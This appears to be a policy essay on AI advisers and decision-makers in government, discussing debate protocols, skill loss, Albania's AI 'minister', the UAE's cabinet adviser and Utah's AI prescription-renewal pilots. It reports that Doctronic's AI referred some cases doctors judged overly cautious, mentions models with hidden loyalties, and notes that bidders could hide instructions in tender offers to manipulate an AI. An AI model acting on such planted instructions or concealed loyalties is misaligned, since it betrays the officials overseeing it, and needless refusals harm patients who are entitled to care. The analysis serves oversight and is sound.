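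Having the advisers argue may be more useful than having them vote. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read. They were right 60% of the time with no help, and 88% of the time when two AI debaters argued for different answers and could quote the text. This is encouraging because the debaters knew much more than the people judging the debate. But each question had a correct answer in the story, which is not true of every dispute about good cause.

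### Advice that an official can check in steps

A referee can refuse a draft more easily if she can find the exact step that fails. Hill describes how such steps get lost when an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves it. Each does a competent job, but the doubts in the original assessment disappear. In the case of the missing doctor's letter, an AI might first note that it found no medical evidence "in the readable documents" and that two scans were illegible. A summary shortens this to "no medical evidence", which becomes the reason for refusing the claim in the draft ruling. Hill's account is theoretical, and no trial has measured how often this happens in government.

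An agency could require the AI to carry each doubt forward to the final draft, next to the finding it affects. Niu's remedy for the Tang problem is a list of the documents the system retrieved but left out, with a short reason for each, such as "duplicate" or "wrong jurisdiction". A reviewer could then check for patterns, such as whether the system regularly leaves out rulings in claimants' favour. Few referees would have time to read such a list in every case, so it would mainly serve auditors. Nobody has yet tested whether these lists improve decisions.

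Making reasoning easy to follow can also reduce accuracy. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics problems. Training only for correct answers made the written solutions harder for people to check in a limited time. Also training for solutions that a weaker model could check kept them readable, but accuracy improved only about half as much. The difference may not be the same for legal rulings and newer models. A benefits agency should accept some loss of accuracy, since a claimant who wants to appeal must also be able to follow the reasons.

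### Practice without the AI

Regular work without AI might preserve officials' skills, and it would show the agency how good those skills still are. It would also leave someone able to keep the office running if the AI failed or the agency wanted to drop its vendor. If referees decided 5% of 10,000 appeals without help and each took two hours longer, they would spend an extra 1,000 hours a year. Some claimants would also wait longer and might get a worse decision, so practising on closed files would be fairer where the law does not require a fresh hearing.

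The colonoscopy studies give this remedy only limited support. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills, but they had stopped using AI entirely for months. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, far more than 5%, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, occasional practice may not be enough. An agency could check this by giving randomly chosen referees regular unaided cases and testing all the referees on the same files a year later.

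New referees need a different rule. They could work without drafts for their first few months, so that they develop a skill to maintain. This would slow the office down most when it was short of experienced staff.

### Goals set in public

An official can refuse an instruction more easily if she can point to a published standard that it breaks. Forethought wants developers to publish the rules their models follow and governments to ban the use of official AI for partisan ends. For unemployment claims, the published rules would include the minister's written policy on doubtful cases. Ministers could no longer rely on vague targets, and some applicants would learn how to word a weak claim.

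Publishing a system's goals makes a bad one easier to find, but someone still has to check them. Niu cites a US health algorithm that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower priority. Few people noticed until outside researchers examined the algorithm in 2019. Niu therefore suggests that the team that decides whether a system is safe to release should be independent of the team that improves its scores.

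A published goal also proves little if the model secretly follows another one. Forethought recommends auditing models and their training data for hidden loyalties, though it expects these to be very hard to detect. Rose Hadshar, a researcher there, told Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that such remedies can shift power from one group to another instead of spreading it. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power and easier for a government to do so. An auditor who reported to the legislature and the courts as well as to ministers would reduce that risk, but each new version of the AI would take longer to approve.

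## Deciding when an AI may hold authority openly

Officials need time, training and money to remain able to refuse an AI's advice, and their review may add little to some routine decisions. For those decisions, an agency could stop requiring an official's signature and let the AI decide in its own name. Albania has given an AI the title of minister, and Utah has approved a path for AI systems to renew and even start prescriptions before a doctor reviews them. The United Arab Emirates has been more cautious, seating an AI in its cabinet only as an adviser.

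### The case for naming the AI

If tests show that a benefits agency's officials catch few of the AI's errors, then the AI is in effect deciding most claims. If the agency named it as the decision-maker, a refused claimant would know what had made the decision and what to contest. In Europe and Britain, she would also not have to argue about whether a human was meaningfully involved, because the safeguards for automated decisions would clearly apply.

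Letting AI decide cases openly could also give officials more time for appeals. If officials spend 20 minutes reviewing each of 10,000 AI drafts, they use about 3,300 hours. They could instead spend more than three hours on each of 1,000 cases where the claimant asked a human to reconsider. Claimants who never asked would get no human attention, so the agency would have to use some of that time to review a random sample of uncontested decisions.

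The usual objection to naming an AI is that nobody can punish it, so naming it hides the minister who set its instructions and the vendor who trained it. This is a good objection to naming only the AI, but a weaker one when the notice also names the official who approved the AI's rules and the agency head who must answer for its errors.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, would become the minister who awarded public tenders. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Procurement is a natural place to try giving an AI open authority. If the AI only advised a human official who signed the contracts, bidders might bribe that official, which is the risk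 the AI was supposed to remove.

Despite the announcement, the presidential decree approving the cabinet left Diella off the list of ministers, according to DW, and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so Diella had a title but people kept the formal authority. The decree did make a named politician answerable for the AI, but he leads the government whose contracts Diella was meant to keep free of corruption. A month later, the government had published nothing about the system's training data, code or human supervision.

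In practice, Diella has mostly answered questions on the portal and appeared in videos. It addressed parliament by video in September 2025, and a few weeks later an IT specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot". 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that it presented a new model of centralised purchasing in another video in November 2026. The government's account of the event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that technology will support every stage of procurement but people will still make the decisions.

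Rama said in his speech at the event that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and would supervise the writing of technical specifications, the setting of maximum budgets and the evaluation of bids. But he also said the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in that system. None of these accounts identifies a tender that Diella has awarded.

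Critics mostly attack the people around the AI. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). That agency is now under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, complained more mildly to DW that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

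These allegations remain unproven, and none of the reports shows that Diella helped to rig anything. Still, they illustrate why a tender can be dishonest even if the AI judging it cannot take a bribe. A corrupt official can write the specification so that only one firm qualifies, and the AI will correctly choose that firm. If Diella awards contracts, its supervision of specifications and budgets will matter more than its title, and so will the independence of whoever supervises Diella.

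### The Emirati cabinet adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the country's National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies from January 2026. Its stated purpose is to analyse decisions as members consider them and to offer technical advice, and it has no power to make the decisions itself.

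No published record appears to show what Emirati ministers have asked their AI system, how often they have followed its answers or whether the minutes mention them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system supplies an occasional figure or settles much of the agenda. It could have more authority than the public is told, whereas Albania's announcement claimed more authority for an AI than it had.

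Using the same system in several seats creates another difficulty. If it advises a federal board on a proposal and then advises the cabinet that reviews it, the second opinion partly repeats the first.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah has published far more detail. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive some rules so that companies can test AI. In January 2026 the office announced that a system from the health company Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". The announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), also quotes a state senator's principle of "doctor, not device", which leaves it unclear who would decide.

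A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her medicine label. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew about 190 common medicines, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

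The signed contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), withdraws the doctors in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

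Two other sources describe the pilot's phases differently from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says phase one covers the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, whereas the agreement counts 250 patients in total. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so practice may come to differ from the published text.

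JD Supra's version would be safer. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, phase one averages fewer than one and a half patients per drug. Most of those patients will be taking common medicines, so the AI could gain authority to renew some drugs before a doctor has checked even one of its decisions about them.

The agreement gives patients several of the protections they need when an AI openly holds authority. Doctronic must tell them at the start that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. They can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor. The company is responsible for the system, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

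Other terms of the agreement are weaker. A doctor may still appear as the named prescriber, and the state promises not to discipline a doctor who only lent their name to the renewal. This is fair to the doctor, who would otherwise be blamed for the AI's mistakes, but a signature on a prescription is useful because the signer answers for it, and here the doctor doesn't. The agreement also excuses the AI from a telehealth rule about keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic promises to log every decision for review, but a patient who wants to contest a renewal would need to see that log herself.

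### The first five months

Doctronic's early figures, published in May 2026, cover phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor considered renewal appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered 31% overly cautious.

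In 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 655 of them and question 65. The second doctor would approve about 43 of the 65, leaving about 22 that neither doctor approved. If the AI acted alone, those 22 patients would receive their medicine.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with it. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to make a similar check by comparing how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another.

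Both doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so both could miss a new symptom that it had failed to ask about. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

How to handle the overcautious cases is a policy question. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines. This would spare some patients a delay but probably expose others to a drug they should have stopped taking. Unless the state sets the balance, a vendor will decide how many unsafe renewals to accept for each needless delay prevented.

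Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, and no disagreement between the AI and a doctor that rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, so these results are for an AI that makes recommendations while doctors decide.

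### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. Their letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) is dated 20 April, although ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) dates it to March. They argued that each renewal is a chance to check for side effects and new drug interactions and to ask whether the medicine still works, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* Without that check, they said, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

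The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a reasonable answer in April, but it depends on human review that the later phases would remove. By the state's own reasoning, the board's objection will be stronger once the AI issues renewals before doctors check them.

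The board also objected to how the AI got its authority. Board members learned about the agreement only after it took effect. The board's head, Alan Smith, told ABC News that the state's message was in essence, "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it." The five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, not doctors, although the state says that practising doctors had vetted the plan. The legislature had authorised such waivers, so voters can trace the decision back to people they elected. But what it approved was a procedure for testing AI in any industry. An office and a company then agreed between themselves that this AI could prescribe.

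The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. If the group had existed before the launch, it might have prevented much of the conflict.

The AI's formal authority is also uncertain because Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the FDA normally oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives would not tell ABC News whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

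### From renewals to first prescriptions

By October 2026 Utah had approved several more pilots. One is with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines and must hand over to a human if it detects, for example, suicidality, mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement from doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before it moves on. Doctronic's published agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's early results, 91% or 97% depending on the way of counting, would have fallen short of Legion's first threshold.

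Another company, Nolla Health, has permission for its AI to write first prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI treats adults with mild or moderate acne and can choose only creams and similar treatments from a preapproved set. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. Two other new pilots, for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October.

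Utah's new health AI pilots could end with AI providing medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Officials there have also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The evaluators will be valuable if they can delay a company's move to the next phase, but much less so if they only report afterwards.

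In April the state had reassured the medical board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions, but six months later another company's AI could. A wrong acne cream is less dangerous than a wrong blood thinner, so the order in which AI gains powers matters less than the harm each power could do. An agency needs a way to judge each new power separately, or it will tend to treat the last approval as an argument for the next.

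### Five conditions for a direct decision

A human signature is supposed to catch errors and to give the affected person someone who can listen and answer. An agency that drops the signature has to provide these things in some other way. A simple measure of the risk is the lasting harm expected from each decision:

*e*(1 − *c*)*H*

where *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *c* the chance that someone finds and reverses the error before it does lasting harm, and *H* the size of that harm.

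Suppose an AI is wrong in 3% of cases. If people find and reverse 80% of the errors in time, six decisions in every 1,000 do lasting harm. If nobody can reverse the errors, 30 do. To be as safe without reversal, the AI could be wrong in no more than 0.6% of cases.

This suggests five conditions, in addition to a law that grants the power:

1. **The decision is reversible.** Someone can undo it before the harm becomes permanent, so *c* can be well above zero.
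2. **It is frequent.** The agency needs many similar cases to estimate *e* with any confidence.
3. **Its outcome is measurable.** The agency can later find out whether a decision was right, including when the AI said no.
4. **A human hears appeals promptly.** That person has the power and the time to change the outcome while changing it still helps.
5. **A named body is responsible.** It pays for errors, publishes the error rate and can switch the system off, and its head can lose the post.

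An agency should check whether each decision meets the conditions, because a broad category such as "prescriptions" or "procurement" can contain both safe and dangerous cases.

| Condition | Prescription renewal | Tender award | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Usually, but not after a serious bleed | Until the contract begins | No, because nobody can return time served |
| Frequent | Yes | Only for standard purchases | Yes, though cases differ widely |
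| Measurable outcome | Partly | Price and delivery, but seldom corruption | No agreed measure |
| Prompt human appeal | Yes, if a doctor is available | Yes, if the contract waits for it | Often too slow |
| Named responsible body | Yes, in Utah's agreement | Possible, if independent of the buyers | Possible |

#### A prescription renewal

Renewing a stable patient's allergy tablets comes close to meeting every condition. The patient can stop taking them and ask for a doctor, and there are enough renewals to reveal a common fault. If the AI renews a blood thinner and misses a dangerous interaction, however, the patient may have a serious bleed before anyone reviews the case.

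Even if Utah's first two phases went well, they would not rule out rare but serious harm. If doctors found no serious harm among 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,250, or 0.24%, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, about 240 of every 100,000 patients would be seriously injured. The real number could be close to zero, but the pilot could not show that.

Phase three would often miss uncommon faults. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals in a month and got five badly wrong, a 5% sample would have about a 23% chance of including any of the five, and a 10% sample about a 41% chance. The state could instead allow direct renewal of low-risk drugs, keep a doctor's prior approval for dangerous ones, and move a drug from one group to the other only after enough patients had taken it under review.

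Other agencies could adapt Utah's rule that the AI can approve a prescription renewal but a doctor decides when the AI declines. A human should make the decision when the AI's answer would do more harm if wrong. In unemployment claims, a wrong refusal is usually worse, so an AI could grant claims directly while officials decided every case it would refuse. With a blood thinner, a wrong approval may be more dangerous, in which case Utah's rule gives less protection.

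#### A tender award

An AI could reasonably award a contract for standard office paper. The buyer can state the requirements exactly, there are many similar purchases to compare the award with, and losing bidders have the money and motive to complain. A required waiting period before the contract starts would give them time to do so while the decision can still be reversed. The agency would also need to test whether bidders can manipulate the AI by hiding instructions in their offers.

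Buying a motorway or a national computer system fails most of the conditions. Such purchases are rare, the government cannot cheaply undo them, and people can disagree for years about whether the winner was the right choice. Corruption is also hard to measure in any tender. At the November event, Rama cited the share of contracts that attract a single bid, 23% in Albania against 32.3% in the European Union. That is useful evidence about competition, but two colluding firms can avoid a single-bid contract by both submitting bids.

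The responsible body would need to be independent of the prime minister and of the ministries that make purchases. Albania's decree did name someone responsible, but it chose the prime minister, who heads the government whose spending the AI was supposed to police.

#### A prison sentence

Prison sentencing does not meet the most important conditions for letting an AI hold authority openly. An appeal court can shorten a sentence but cannot return the months already served. Reoffending rates measure success at only one purpose of punishment, and people disagree about what a crime deserves. An AI could match past sentences perfectly and reproduce whatever was unjust about them.

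Human judges fail the same conditions, and nobody knows a judge's error rate at sentencing either. But the conditions are a substitute for a person who hears the defendant, weighs the case and answers for the result. Where such a person exists, the sentence rests on that person's judgment and accountability instead. If the judge signs an AI's sentence without weighing it, the defendant has neither a responsible person's judgment nor an AI that meets the conditions. Naming the AI would reveal this, but it would not make the sentence acceptable.

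The conditions could also keep AI out of decisions where it would do the most good. If an AI proved far better than doctors at an emergency decision that nobody could reverse, more patients would die if a human had to make it. The agency could relax the first condition in that case, because survival is measurable and many cases would show how much better the AI was. It could not make the same exception for sentencing, because no number of cases would show that the AI's sentences were right.
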